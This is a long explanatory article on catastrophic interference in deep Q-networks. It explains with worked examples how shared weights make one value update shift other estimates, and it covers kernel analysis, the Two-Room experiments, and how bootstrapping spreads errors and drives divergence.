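# Catastrophic interference in deep Q-learning: how one value update degrades other estimates, and how the damage is measured

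## What is a deep Q-network, and what does it mean for one update to interfere with another estimate?

Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to make decisions by trial and error. The network estimates how much reward each available action will bring, a program acts on those estimates, and the outcomes become training data for better estimates. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind made the method famous in 2015 with the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play dozens of Atari video games from screen images.

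Catastrophic interference is one way such training goes wrong. Every estimate depends on the same weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so a correction for one situation also shifts the estimates for others. A long series of corrections can erase much of what the network had learned.

### Q-learning with a table

Reinforcement learning treats a problem as a loop. At each step the agent, which is the program that learns, observes a *state* (its current situation) and picks an *action*. The environment returns a reward, which is just a number, and a new state. A *policy* is any rule for picking actions, and the agent's aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the total at stake is

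r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its size.

A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), estimates this total for an agent that takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. The *greedy action* in a state is the one with the highest Q-value. If all the Q-values were exactly right, an agent that always took the greedy action would act optimally. While they are still wrong, the agent usually takes the greedy action but occasionally takes a random one, so that it keeps learning about the alternatives.

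Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989 as a rule for improving these estimates from experience. In its simplest form it keeps a table with one cell for each state-action pair. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The rule forms a *target* from the reward and the best Q-value at the new state, subtracts the current estimate to get the *temporal-difference error* δ (TD error for short), and moves the estimate a fraction α of the way to the target:

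δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

In a corridor of five cells, an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal in cell 5, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. With γ = 0.9, the true value of moving right is 10 from cell 4, 9 from cell 3 and 8.1 from cell 2. In this example, the table starts with the correct 10 for cell 4, but only 4 for cell 3 and 3 for cell 2. The agent moves right from cell 3, gets a reward of 0 and arrives in cell 4, where the highest Q-value is 10. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the TD error is 9 − 4 = 5. With α = 0.1, the entry for cell 3 rises from 4 to 4.5, and no other entry changes.

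The target in this example contains one of the learner's own estimates, the 10 at cell 4. Building targets from existing estimates is called *bootstrapping*. It lets the agent learn from every step without waiting for the episode to end, but an error in one estimate can carry over into the target for another. In a table, the estimates still converge to the true optimal values with probability 1, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

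### Replacing the table with a network

A table needs a cell for everything that could happen, and a video game has far more possible screens than any computer could list. A table also cannot generalise: experience in one state leaves the estimates for similar states untouched, so the agent has to learn each of them from scratch. A Q-network solves both problems. It takes the state as input, outputs one Q-value per action, and computes all of them from a single set of weights θ. The learning rule keeps its shape, except that it now adjusts weights where it used to adjust a cell:

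θ ← θ + αδ ∇Q(s, a)

The gradient ∇Q(s, a) has one number per weight, which gives how fast Q(s, a) would rise if that weight rose slightly. The update therefore changes each weight in proportion to its influence on Q(s, a). But the network uses the same weights to compute its estimates for other state-action pairs, and nothing in the update rule keeps those estimates fixed. How far another estimate moves depends on how much its gradient overlaps with ∇Q(s, a), a quantity researchers call the kernel.

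With a neural network, this bare rule typically gives unstable performance, as Liu, White and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning*, so DQN adds two devices. The first is the *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state). At each step the algorithm draws a random batch from the buffer and averages the update over it, so that consecutive, nearly identical experiences do not dominate training. Q-learning can reuse old transitions because its target uses the best next action, regardless of what the agent did next. The second is the *target network*, an older copy of the Q-network that supplies the max term in the target. The algorithm refreshes this copy periodically (every 100 to 800 steps in the settings that Liu and colleagues tried), and the targets stay fixed between refreshes.

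### When a change counts as interference

If we replace the corridor's table with a network and repeat the same update, the estimate for moving right from cell 3 again goes from 4 to 4.5. But the estimates for moving right from cells 2 and 4 might also rise, say by 0.3 each.

At cell 2 the estimate was 3 and the true value is 8.1, so the rise to 3.3 is an improvement, which the agent got without visiting cell 2. This is *positive generalisation*, a fall in the error at state-action pairs that were not in the update, and it is the main reason for using a network. At cell 4 the estimate was exactly right before it rose to 10.3, so the update introduced an error. This is *interference*, a rise in the error at some state-action pairs caused by an update for other data. Both estimates rose by the same amount, but the effect on the error depended on where each estimate started.

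Researchers use a third word, *churn*, for any change in the network's outputs on inputs outside the training batch, whether helpful or harmful. Both of the 0.3 changes are churn. Measuring churn alone therefore shows how much an update changes other estimates, but not whether it makes them worse.

Liu and colleagues stress that whether an error has risen also depends on what it is measured against. The corridor example used the distance from the true value. In realistic problems the true values are unknown, so researchers often use the TD error, which needs only the network and some stored transitions. The two measures can disagree, even when the values are stored in a table. When the entry for cell 3 rose from 4 to 4.5, the target for moving right from cell 2 rose from 3.6 to 4.05 (assuming that moving right was the greedy action in cell 3). The TD error at cell 2 grew from 0.6 to 1.05,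 although no estimate had become worse. Between refreshes, a target network prevents this particular confusion because its targets do not change with the update.

Interference in this sense changes the value estimates, but it may not change the agent's score. If the estimate for moving left from cell 4 also rose by 0.3, moving right would still be the greedy action there, and the agent would behave exactly as before. In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) define interference in terms of the values because damage from an update may not affect the agent's performance until several steps later, if at all.

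In the 2020 paper, interference is catastrophic when it causes significant forgetting, so an increase of 0.3 at one cell does not qualify. Researchers typically see catastrophic interference only when consecutive training examples are correlated or when the network learns one task after another.

### Where the term comes from

The word "catastrophic" predates deep reinforcement learning. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen used it in 1989 to describe interference in small neural networks, and Robert French reviewed their work and a decade of responses to it in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999). McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 sums that involve adding one (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within one to five passes over the new sums, accuracy on the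 old ones fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent. After five more passes it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth pass it was zero. Accuracy also fell sharply in the first passes on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets.

In the 1959 experiments that McCloskey and Cohen used for comparison, by contrast, people who learned a second list of word pairs lost the first only gradually. This is why catastrophic interference is distinguished from the ordinary interference that any memory shows. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on two such lists mixed together, it learned both, so the catastrophic interference came from the order of the data. A replay buffer is in effect an attempt to restore the mixture.

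French attributes catastrophic forgetting to the same single set of shared weights that lets a network generalise, and most later work has kept this diagnosis. He describes testing for forgetting either by examining the network on the old material or by retraining it on that material and timing how long it takes. Some networks that completely fail the first test relearn very quickly, which means that much of the old knowledge had survived in the weights in some form. Others save no time in relearning.

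### The Two-Room gridworld

McCloskey and Cohen chose the order of their lists, but the order of a reinforcement learning agent's experience depends on its own movements, and it may spend thousands of steps in one part of its environment before it reaches another. The Alberta group behind the 2020 and 2023 papers built a small test environment to show how this affects a DQN. It has two unconnected rooms in which the best behaviour is opposite. In the 2020 version, the agent should go up and right in one room and down and left in the other. The input consists of the agent's position and a 0 or 1 identifying the room, so the network has enough information to distinguish the rooms.

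Liu and colleagues trained each agent in room one for 10,000 steps, long enough to learn a nearly optimal policy. They then moved it to room two for 70,000 steps, far more than it needed, and returned it to room one for the last 10,000. They compared two DQN agents, which used different optimisers (the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes), with a Q-learning agent that used *tile coding*.

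Tile coding is a hand-designed way to represent states. The designer lays several grids over the space of positions, each slightly offset from the others, so every position falls into exactly one tile of each grid. Each tile has its own weight for each action, and the Q-value is the sum of the weights for that action across the position's tiles. The 2020 experiment used 16 grids, so each update changed only 16 weights. An update at one position also changes the estimates for nearby positions, which share some of its tiles, but not for distant positions, which share none. The designers also gave each of the two rooms its own tiles, so the rooms shared no weights.

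The tile-coding agent's learning in one room caused no interference in the other. Both DQN agents did worse when they returned to room one. The one using the RMSProp optimiser never got back to the optimal policy. The one using Adam, a related optimiser that adds momentum, learned room one more slowly than an agent starting from scratch. Measured by relearning time, the DQN agents kept no benefit from their first 10,000 steps, and their training since then had left them worse off. These results are averages over ten runs.

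Replay could not have helped much. The largest buffer Liu and colleagues tried in that paper's main experiments held 2,000 transitions, so a buffer of that size would have lost its last transitions from room one soon after the move, with more than 65,000 steps in room two left.

The 2023 version, by Liu and colleagues, is simpler. It used two rooms of 20 by 20 cells. The best policy led from the top left to the bottom right in room one and the opposite way in room two. A third of the way through training, the experimenters moved the agent permanently from room one to room two. They tested its current policy in room one offline, without letting it learn from the tests. As training in room two went on, DQN's performance in room one collapsed, while that of a linear Q-learning agent with tile coding stayed high. Because the agent never trains in room one again, this version measures the loss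 as it happens. The 2020 version measures it when the agent returns, so the results also reflect the agent's attempts to relearn.

The experiment cannot show how common interference is in ordinary tasks, because its designers built the environment to provoke it, and the two rooms of 400 cells each would fit in a small table. It does show that the loss was avoidable, since every agent's experience switched between rooms, the input always identified the room, and the tile coder was unharmed. It is less clear from this comparison why the DQN was harmed, because it differs from the tile coder in several ways at once: it learns its own features, it is nonlinear, and most of its weights contribute to most of its estimates. The tile coder avoided interference by using separate tiles for each room, which also meant that nothing learned in one room could help in the other. That does no harm when the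 rooms require opposite behaviour, but it would be a serious disadvantage if they were alike.

### Other failures that look similar

Interference is easy to confuse with several related problems that can also make an agent lose a skill during training.

*Forgetting between separate tasks* is the problem most closely related to interference within a single task. It is studied in continual learning, where a system learns one task after another. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, examines how the difference between a new task and the first one affects performance on the first. In such work the experimenter decides where one task ends and the next begins, and can compare scores on the old task before and after the system learns the new one. A DQN learning a single task has no such boundary. The rules of the game stay fixed, and the data shift only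 because the agent has moved or changed its policy. The Two-Room gridworld is an intermediate case because it is formally one problem with one optimal policy, but its data arrive in blocks, as they would from separate tasks.

*Divergence* means that the Q-values grow without limit. It can happen when a learner combines bootstrapping with shared weights and trains on data from a policy other than the one it is evaluating, as Q-learning does. The spillover that causes interference also contributes to divergence, because an update that raises one estimate may also raise the estimate used to compute its next target. But interference can occur without divergence, since a network can lose everything it learned about room one while every Q-value stays within a sensible range.

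*Plasticity loss* is a network's declining ability to fit new targets as training goes on, whereas interference damages estimates it has already learned. The two can be hard to tell apart from an agent's performance, as the Adam agent's slow return to room one shows. If training in room two had only erased what the agent learned in room one, it should have relearned room one about as fast as a new agent, but it was slower. Values carried over from room two may have been wrong for room one and taken time to undo, which would be interference in the other direction. Or 70,000 steps of training may have left the weights in a state that slowed all new learning, which would be plasticity loss. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged the wider difficulty in 2023. Other researchers had by then documented loss of capacity under changing targets and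 rapid changes in the greedy policy, and Liu and colleagues thought both might be present in their own results. One way to check for plasticity loss would be to test whether the trained network fits arbitrary new targets as quickly as a fresh network does.

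## Why does updating one state-action pair change the estimate at another?

A Q-network uses the same weights for every state-action pair, so a small update at one pair also changes the estimates at others. The change at another pair is approximately the product of the step size, the TD error at the trained pair, and the inner product of the gradients of the two pairs' Q-values with respect to the weights.

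### From a change in weights to a change in another estimate

Call the state-action pair in the update x, and any other pair y. The Q-network's learning rule changes the weights by

Δθ = αδ ∇Q(x)

where δ is the TD error at x. The gradient ∇Q(x) points in the direction along which Q(x) rises fastest. The weights move that way if the estimate was below its target, and the opposite way if it was above.

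To find how Q(y) responds to the update, multiply each weight's change by the matching entry of the gradient at y and add up the results. The dot below stands for that sum, the inner product:

change in Q(y) ≈ ∇Q(y) · Δθ

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. It treats Q(y) as a straight-line function of the weights near their current values, and its error shrinks with the square of the weight change. Substituting the first line into the second gives

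change in Q(y) ≈ α k(y, x) δ, where k(y, x) = ∇Q(y) · ∇Q(x)

Here k is the *neural tangent kernel* (the kernel, for short), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues named in 2018. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) used this expansion to study why Q-values sometimes grow without limit. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) used the version for a single trained pair to explain churn.

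When y is x, the kernel is the squared length of the gradient, which cannot be negative, so the trained estimate moves a fraction αk(x, x) of the distance towards its target. For any other pair y, Q(y) moves in the same direction as Q(x) if the kernel is positive, moves in the opposite direction if it is negative, and does not change if it is zero. Q(y) changes by k(y, x)/k(x, x) for each unit that Q(x) changes.

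The target for y appears nowhere in the formula. Q(y) moves by the same amount whether it was badly wrong or exactly right.

### Three pairs worked in full

The simplest Q-function with shared weights is linear. Each state-action pair has a fixed list of features φ, and Q is the inner product θ · φ. The gradient of Q with respect to the weights θ is φ, so the kernel between two pairs is the inner product of their features. Achiam and colleagues prove that in this case the formula above is exact and the kernel never changes.

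This example uses two weights, θ = (1, 2.5), a step size α = 0.5, and three state-action pairs, A, B and C. B and C have the same state but different actions. The targets stay fixed, as they would between refreshes of a target network.

| Pair | Features φ | Estimate | Target | TD error | Kernel with A | Estimate after updating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.5 |
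| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.3 | 1.7 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| C | (0, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The estimate for B, for example, is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 2.3. An update for A alone changes the weights by 0.5 × 1.0 × (1, 0) = (0.5, 0), so θ becomes (1.5, 2.5). Recomputing the estimates gives Q(A) = 1.5, Q(B) = 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 2.7, and Q(C) = 2.5. The kernel formula gives the same changes directly:

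- A: 0.5 × 1 × 1.0 = 0.5
- B: 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.4
- C: 0.5 × 0 × 1.0 = 0

The update did not include B, yet B's estimate moved four-fifths as far as A's. If the agent kept training on A alone until Q(A) reached its target of 2.0, Q(B) would end at 3.1. Updates for A don't change C's estimate because A and C have no non-zero features in common, but an update for B would change the estimates for both A and C.

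### All the pairs at once

A DQN averages its update over a batch, and every pair in the batch moves the others. Achiam and colleagues put the whole effect into one line. They take a finite set of state-action pairs, stack all the Q-values into one vector Q, and write the expected update as

Q′ ≈ Q + αKD(TQ − Q)

The vector TQ holds the expected target for each pair, so TQ − Q is the list of expected TD errors. Bootstrapping enters here, because the operator T builds the targets out of Q itself. (Achiam and colleagues leave the target network out of their analysis. With one, T would act on the older copy's values.)

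D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the probabilities of drawing each state-action pair from the replay buffer, so it weights each pair's TD error by how often the pair appears in training.

K contains the kernel for every combination of two state-action pairs. Its diagonal entries determine how much each pair's error changes its own estimate, and its off-diagonal entries determine how much that error changes other estimates. A pair missing from the buffer has a zero in D, so its error contributes nothing to the update. Its own estimate can still change, because its row of K may have non-zero entries for pairs in the buffer.

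For A, B and C, the matrix is

| K | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Suppose the buffer supplies the three pairs equally often, so that each diagonal entry of D is 1/3. At the original weights, the TD errors are 1.0, −0.6 and 0. Weighting them by row B of K gives 0.8 × 1.0 + 1 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2, and multiplying by α/3 gives a change in Q(B) of about 0.03. Q(B) rises even though B is in the training data and its own TD error is negative, because A's contribution outweighs B's own correction. Q(C) falls by 0.06, although it was already at its target. Q(A) rises by about 0.09, a little over half of what it would have gained without B's influence.

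In the special case of a table, each state-action pair has its own weight, so each gradient has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. The gradients do not overlap, so K is the identity matrix, and the update for a single visited pair reduces to the ordinary Q-learning rule. Because K is diagonal, updating one pair leaves every other estimate unchanged, which prevents both interference and positive generalisation.

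The tile coder in the Two-Room experiment falls in between. Its features are zeros and ones, so the kernel for two positions and the same action is the number of tiles they share. With 16 grids, a position has a kernel of 16 with itself, so when its estimate is updated, the estimate at a neighbour sharing four of those tiles moves a quarter as far.

### Where the overlap comes from in a real network

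In a deep network nobody chooses the features by hand, so the overlap depends on the architecture, the inputs and the current weights. With a single hidden layer, the kernel is short enough to write out. Let hidden unit i compute hᵢ(s) = max(0, wᵢ · s), where s is the state as a list of numbers. (This is the common ReLU unit, which is off whenever its weighted input is negative.) Let the output for action a be the sum of uₐᵢ hᵢ(s) over the units. Differentiating with respect to both layers of weights gives, for the pairs (s₁, a) and (s₂, b),

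k = [Σ hᵢ(s₁) hᵢ(s₂), only if a = b] + (s₁ · s₂) × Σ uₐᵢ u_bᵢ

where the second sum runs over the units that are on in both states.

The first term comes from the output weights. Each action has its own output weights, so this term is zero when the two actions differ. When the actions are the same, the term is large if the two states activate the same hidden units, and it is never negative because ReLU units never output less than zero.

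The second term comes from the hidden weights, which all states and actions share. The factor s₁ · s₂ makes it large when the inputs look alike. Two screens from the same Atari game share most of their background, and for this reason Bengio, Pineau and Precup, in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020), expect successive Atari states to have positive overlap. Pixel brightness is never negative, so in this small network an update for one action never moves that action's estimates at two different screens in opposite directions.

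This term also couples different actions. Raising the estimate for one action raises the estimate for another if their output weights have the same sign on most of the active units, and lowers it if the signs mostly differ. The original DQN has this coupling on a larger scale. It passes four consecutive frames through three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer before splitting into one output per action, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes. The convolutional filters in these shared layers, called the trunk, reuse the same weights at every position on the screen, so two screens can overlap even when similar shapes appear in different places.

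The kernel is a sum over all the weights, so removing the overlap in one layer does not remove it in the others. *Elephant Neural Networks* (2023) makes this point about sparse representations, in which only a few hidden units are active for any input. Sparsity shrinks the first term, but with other kinds of unit, the second term depends on each unit's slope, which can be steep where the output is close to zero. As a remedy, the paper proposes a unit whose output and slope are both near zero over most of its range.

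### What the linear picture leaves out

The first-order formula leaves out second-order terms, which come from the curvature of the network's output and become important when the step is large. For example, a network with two weights in a row and an input of 1 has Q = u × w. If both weights are 1 and the target is 2, the gradient is (1, 1), the kernel of the pair with itself is 2, and the TD error is 1. With α = 0.25, the formula gives a new estimate of 1.5, but each weight becomes 1.25 and the true estimate is 1.5625. With α = 0.5, the formula gives exactly the target of 2, but the true estimate is 2.25. Doubling the step quadruples the gap, from 0.0625 to 0.25.

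Achiam and colleagues list four ways deep Q-learning can fail, the first of which is a breakdown of the linear approximation. If the learning rate is too high, the changes in the Q-values bear no useful relation to the TD errors. Their algorithm guards against this by shrinking each step until the change in the batch's Q-values lines up with the batch's TD errors.

The kernel changes as the weights change. In the same example, it is 2 before the smaller update and 1.25² + 1.25² = 3.125 after it. The formula therefore describes one step from the current weights, and the next step needs a new kernel. Bengio and colleagues differentiated the overlap and found that its rate of change depends on the curvature of the output at both pairs. A linear function has no curvature, so its kernel stays constant.

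How much the kernel changes during training has to be measured. In their Atari experiments, Bengio and colleagues found that the overlap between output gradients settled after the first few epochs. This is some evidence that the kernel stabilizes, though a steady average could hide large changes between particular pairs. Researchers can also recompute the kernel during training, as *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025) does every 10,000 environment steps on 256 samples.

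The derivation assumes that the weights move straight along the gradient, but DQN agents usually train with optimisers such as RMSProp or Adam, as in the Two-Room experiment. Both give each weight its own step size, which is larger for weights whose recent gradients were small, and this acts as a multiplier on that weight's contribution to the kernel. In the three-pair example, suppose that the first weight has a multiplier of 1 and the second a multiplier of 4. Under the plain rule, an update for B moves Q(C) 0.6 times as far as Q(B). With the multipliers, the weights change in the ratio 0.8 to 2.4, and the same update moves Q(C) about 1.15 times as far as Q(B).

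Adam also uses momentum, stepping along a running average of past gradients. At the usual setting, the current batch contributes only a tenth of that average. If the agent updates A and then C, the plain rule does nothing at the second step because C's TD error is zero, but momentum keeps pushing Q(A) and Q(B) upwards. *Correcting Momentum in Temporal Difference Learning* (2021) calls such gradients "doubly stale", because both the network and its targets have changed since the optimiser computed them. Bengio and colleagues suggest that momentum may also help, since the average changes slowly and should make the overlap itself less erratic.

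*AdamO* (Qiao, Yue et al., 2026) derives the linear approximation for Adam. Adam's per-weight multipliers enter the kernel, and a running average of past TD errors replaces the current one. To reach a usable equation, the derivation assumes small steps, fixed greedy actions, and a late phase of training in which the gradients and multipliers are nearly constant.

### How far kernel theory had come by late 2026

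The formula for a single step needs few assumptions, but predicting a whole training run is much harder, even in the linear case, where the kernel is constant and the formula is exact. In *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, Wang (2026) recalls the classical counterexamples in which linear value learning diverges, and notes recent analysis in which linear Q-learning stays bounded but may never settle on a solution. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) proves, using only two features, that convergence is not guaranteed in general when the agent mostly takes greedy actions and sometimes explores. Wang guarantees convergence by restricting the features to ones that average values without amplifying differences between them. One of his applications trains only the output weights on top of a frozen, pretrained network.

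Most of the theory for deep networks assumes that they are extremely wide. As the hidden layers grow towards infinite width, each weight needs to move less and less, and the kernel stays at its initial value. Achiam and colleagues remarked in 2019 that deep Q-learning should then behave much like linear TD learning, but they did not work out the details. Xu and Gu (2020) gave one of the early convergence rates for very wide networks. As summarised in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the part of the error that comes from finite width shrinks only with the sixth root of the width, so halving it takes a network 64 times as wide. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) extends the constant-kernel result to TD updates on a fixed dataset.

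A DQN's dataset is not fixed, and in November 2026 St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, dropped that assumption. They divide training into intervals, with one batch and one set of frozen targets in each, and solve for the Q-values in closed form. For a batch containing only the pair x, their solution reduces to

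change in Q(y) = [k(y, x)/k(x, x)] × (1 − e^(−t k(x, x))) × δ

after training for a time t. For short times this is the one-step formula with t in place of α. For long times the exponential vanishes and Q(x) reaches its target, which for A and B gives the final values of 2.0 and 3.1 found above.

St-Arnaud and colleagues still assume an infinitely wide network with a constant kernel, a deterministic environment and finitely many state-action pairs. They tested the closed-form solution, in place of a network, on a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door. The training loss jumped whenever new data arrived and then fell back close to zero, which shows that learning under the formula is stable in that environment. The test did not examine whether a DQN of ordinary size follows the formula.

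The infinite-width limit probably doesn't describe a real DQN exactly. Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani (2022) point out in *Deep Q-learning* that in this limit the outputs for different actions behave like separately trained networks, so the theory omits the coupling between actions through the trunk. They add that even a constant kernel gives different values at different state-action pairs, and a reinforcement learning agent keeps visiting new pairs. Their model treats this variation as a bounded uncertainty. The limit also assumes random starting weights, whereas a DQN fits each new set of targets with weights already shaped by earlier targets. According to *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026), the usual guarantee of a well-behaved starting kernel then no longer holds.

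A constant kernel also rules out feature learning, because learning features changes which states the network treats as similar. Two results from autumn 2026 allow the hidden weights to learn. One of them, *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, proves exponential convergence for two-layer networks in a different wide limit, provided that the network settles towards its current targets faster than the targets shift in response. The proof extends to a softened form of Q-learning, but it assumes continuous-time training on unlimited data and gives no guarantee for finite networks or ordinary gradient steps.

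Li and colleagues analyze finite two-layer networks, with one gradient step for each copy of the target network. They show that updating both layers picks up the pattern in the targets much more strongly than updating the output weights alone. Their guarantees hold for a family of problems they constructed for the purpose, with purely random exploration. They also give each stage of the episode its own network, so an update at one stage cannot change an estimate at another. A DQN uses a single set of weights for all stages, so its updates can spill over between early and late states.

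## When does the change do harm, and how do bootstrapping and shifting data spread it?

The kernel determines how far an update for one pair moves the estimate at another, but whether the move helps depends on which way each estimate is wrong. With a positive kernel, the update improves the second estimate if both were too low or both too high, and worsens it if one was too low and the other too high.

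### The sign rule

Let δ(x) and δ(y) be the TD errors at the trained pair x and another pair y, and hold the targets fixed. The update moves Q(y) by about αk(y, x)δ(x), which leaves an error of δ(y) − αk(y, x)δ(x) at y. To first order, half the squared error at y therefore changes by

−α × k(y, x) × δ(x) × δ(y)

The squared error at y falls if the product of the kernel and the two errors is positive, and rises if it is negative. Bengio and colleagues use the same product, which equals the inner product of the two pairs' loss gradients (the gradient alignment).

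In the three-pair example, A's error was 1.0, B's was −0.6 and the kernel between them was 0.8. Updating A raised Q(B) from 2.3 to 2.7 while B's target stayed at 1.7, so B's error went from −0.6 to −1.0 and its square from 0.36 to 1.00. If B's target had been 3.5, the same update would have cut its error from 1.2 to 0.8.

The rule does not cover overshooting. If B's target had been 2.4, its error would have gone from 0.1 to −0.3, and the update would have done harm even though the errors at A and B had the same sign. The most accurate estimates are the easiest to damage, because an estimate that moves by more than twice its error ends up further from its target than it began, and one already at its target can only get worse.

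### Why neighbouring states have opposite errors

Consecutive states in a game look alike, so the kernel between them is usually positive. If their errors also had the same sign, each update would improve the estimates at neighbouring states. Bootstrapping often prevents the errors from sharing a sign, because every target contains the estimate at the next state.

Suppose the corridor's estimates for moving right are all correct except at cell 3, where the estimate is 10 and the true value is 9. The target for cell 3 is still 9, so its TD error is −1. The target for cell 2 has risen to 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the estimate there is 8.1, so its TD error is +0.9. One wrong estimate has produced TD errors of opposite sign at adjacent cells. An update at cell 2 raises the estimate at cell 3 further above its true value, and an update at cell 3 lowers the estimate at cell 2 below its true value.

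Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with six consecutive states, no rewards and γ = 1, so each state's target is the next state's estimate. If the estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the TD errors are all +1 (leaving out the last state, which has no successor). If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors alternate between +1 and −1. The average size of the errors is the same in both cases. But if the kernel is close to 1 between all the states, an update that raises one estimate raises them all. This moves every estimate in the rising sequence toward its target, but only about half of those in the alternating one. The example assumes fixed targets. If the targets moved too, raising every estimate equally would leave every TD error unchanged.

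To look for this effect in practice, they trained DQN agents on the Atari game MsPacman with various learning rates and network sizes. They recorded how much the sign of the TD error varied within windows of five steps. This *sign variance* is zero when all five errors have the same sign and largest when they split three to two. Sign variance correlated with the average kernel (r = 0.71), and agents with high values of both performed much worse. A much smaller learning rate weakened the effect but needed many more updates to reach a similar score. The evidence comes from one game, and the correlation does not show whether large kernels cause mixed signs or the other way round. Bengio and colleagues believe the two compound each other.

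A second experiment, which used stored MsPacman play from an expert agent, tested bootstrapping more directly. They trained some networks to match a trained agent's fixed Q-values and others to match bootstrapped targets, and measured the terms that govern how gradient alignment changes during training. The term containing the product of two states' errors was negative much more often with bootstrapped targets. They argue that this conflict may disappear as the network converges in ordinary regression, but that it compounds with every update in TD learning.

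### How a wrong value travels

In Q-learning, a damaged estimate becomes part of the targets for the state-action pairs that lead to it, whereas in supervised learning it does not affect the labels for other examples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as an error propagating backward. With γ = 0.99, an error of 10 adds 9.9 to the target one step earlier and is still about 3.7 after learning has carried it back 100 steps.

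An error that has spread is also harder to detect. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the TD error, averaged over possible outcomes, reflects the difference between the value errors at consecutive states, so these errors can partly cancel. With a discount factor of 0.99, if every estimate along a path is 10 too high, every target is 9.9 too high and the average TD error is only −0.1. The updates then correct the mistake very slowly.

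Errors can also grow, because without a target network an update moves its own target. Let x′ be the next state paired with its greedy action, and suppose that this action stays the same. Updating x moves Q(x) by αk(x, x)δ and moves its target by γαk(x′, x)δ, so the new TD error is

[1 − α(k(x, x) − γk(x′, x))] × δ

For small steps, the error shrinks if k(x, x) is larger than γk(x′, x). If k(x, x) is smaller, the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it, and the error grows. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) call this "self-excitation" in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*.

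A two-state example from John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy is a simple case of this growth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses it to introduce its experiments. A single weight w gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. State 1 leads to state 2, so the target for state 1 is γ × 2w. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and w = 1, the target is 1.8 and the TD error is 0.8. One update raises w to 1.08, which raises the target to 1.944 and the error to 0.864. If training uses only state 1, every update increases w by 8 per cent.

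Updates at state 2 would pull w back towards zero. An agent that learned only from its current behaviour would make several such updates for each one at state 1, and w would converge to 0. The runaway growth therefore occurs only with *off-policy* data, meaning data whose mix of states differs from what the policy being learned would produce. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the combination of off-policy data, bootstrapping and function approximation (such as a neural network) the *deadly triad*.

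The loop can also inflate values without making them grow for ever. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe what happens after a rewarded transition. The reward raises Q(s, a), and because the next state s′ looks similar to s, Q(s′, a) rises too. After enough updates, a becomes the greedy action at s′, so its inflated value enters the target for Q(s, a) and raises it again. They consider the idealised case in which one such transition is replayed repeatedly and the two estimates rise together. Then k(x′, x) equals k(x, x), the TD error shrinks by a small fraction at each update, and Q(s, a) climbs to r/(1 − γ). For a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 100, the value of collecting that reward at every step for ever.

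Their evidence comes from the Atari game Alien, which has 18 actions. In batches of 32 transitions, they counted how often the greedy action at the next state matched the action just taken. Chance alone would give fewer than two matches per batch on average, and the counts were consistently well above that. This fits the proposed loop, but an agent walking down a passage also has good reason to repeat its last action, and the count does not distinguish the two explanations.

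To analyze many pairs at once, Yue and colleagues build a matrix by multiplying the kernels between the next pairs and the trained pairs by γ, then subtracting the kernels among the trained pairs. If this matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, some combination of TD errors grows at every step. This result assumes that the steps are very small and that the kernel and greedy actions have stopped changing. In their tests on stored robot-control data, a positive eigenvalue reliably coincided with divergence. In one run, they used steps 450 to 500 to predict a collapse at step 605, and the network's weights and predictions broke down at that step.

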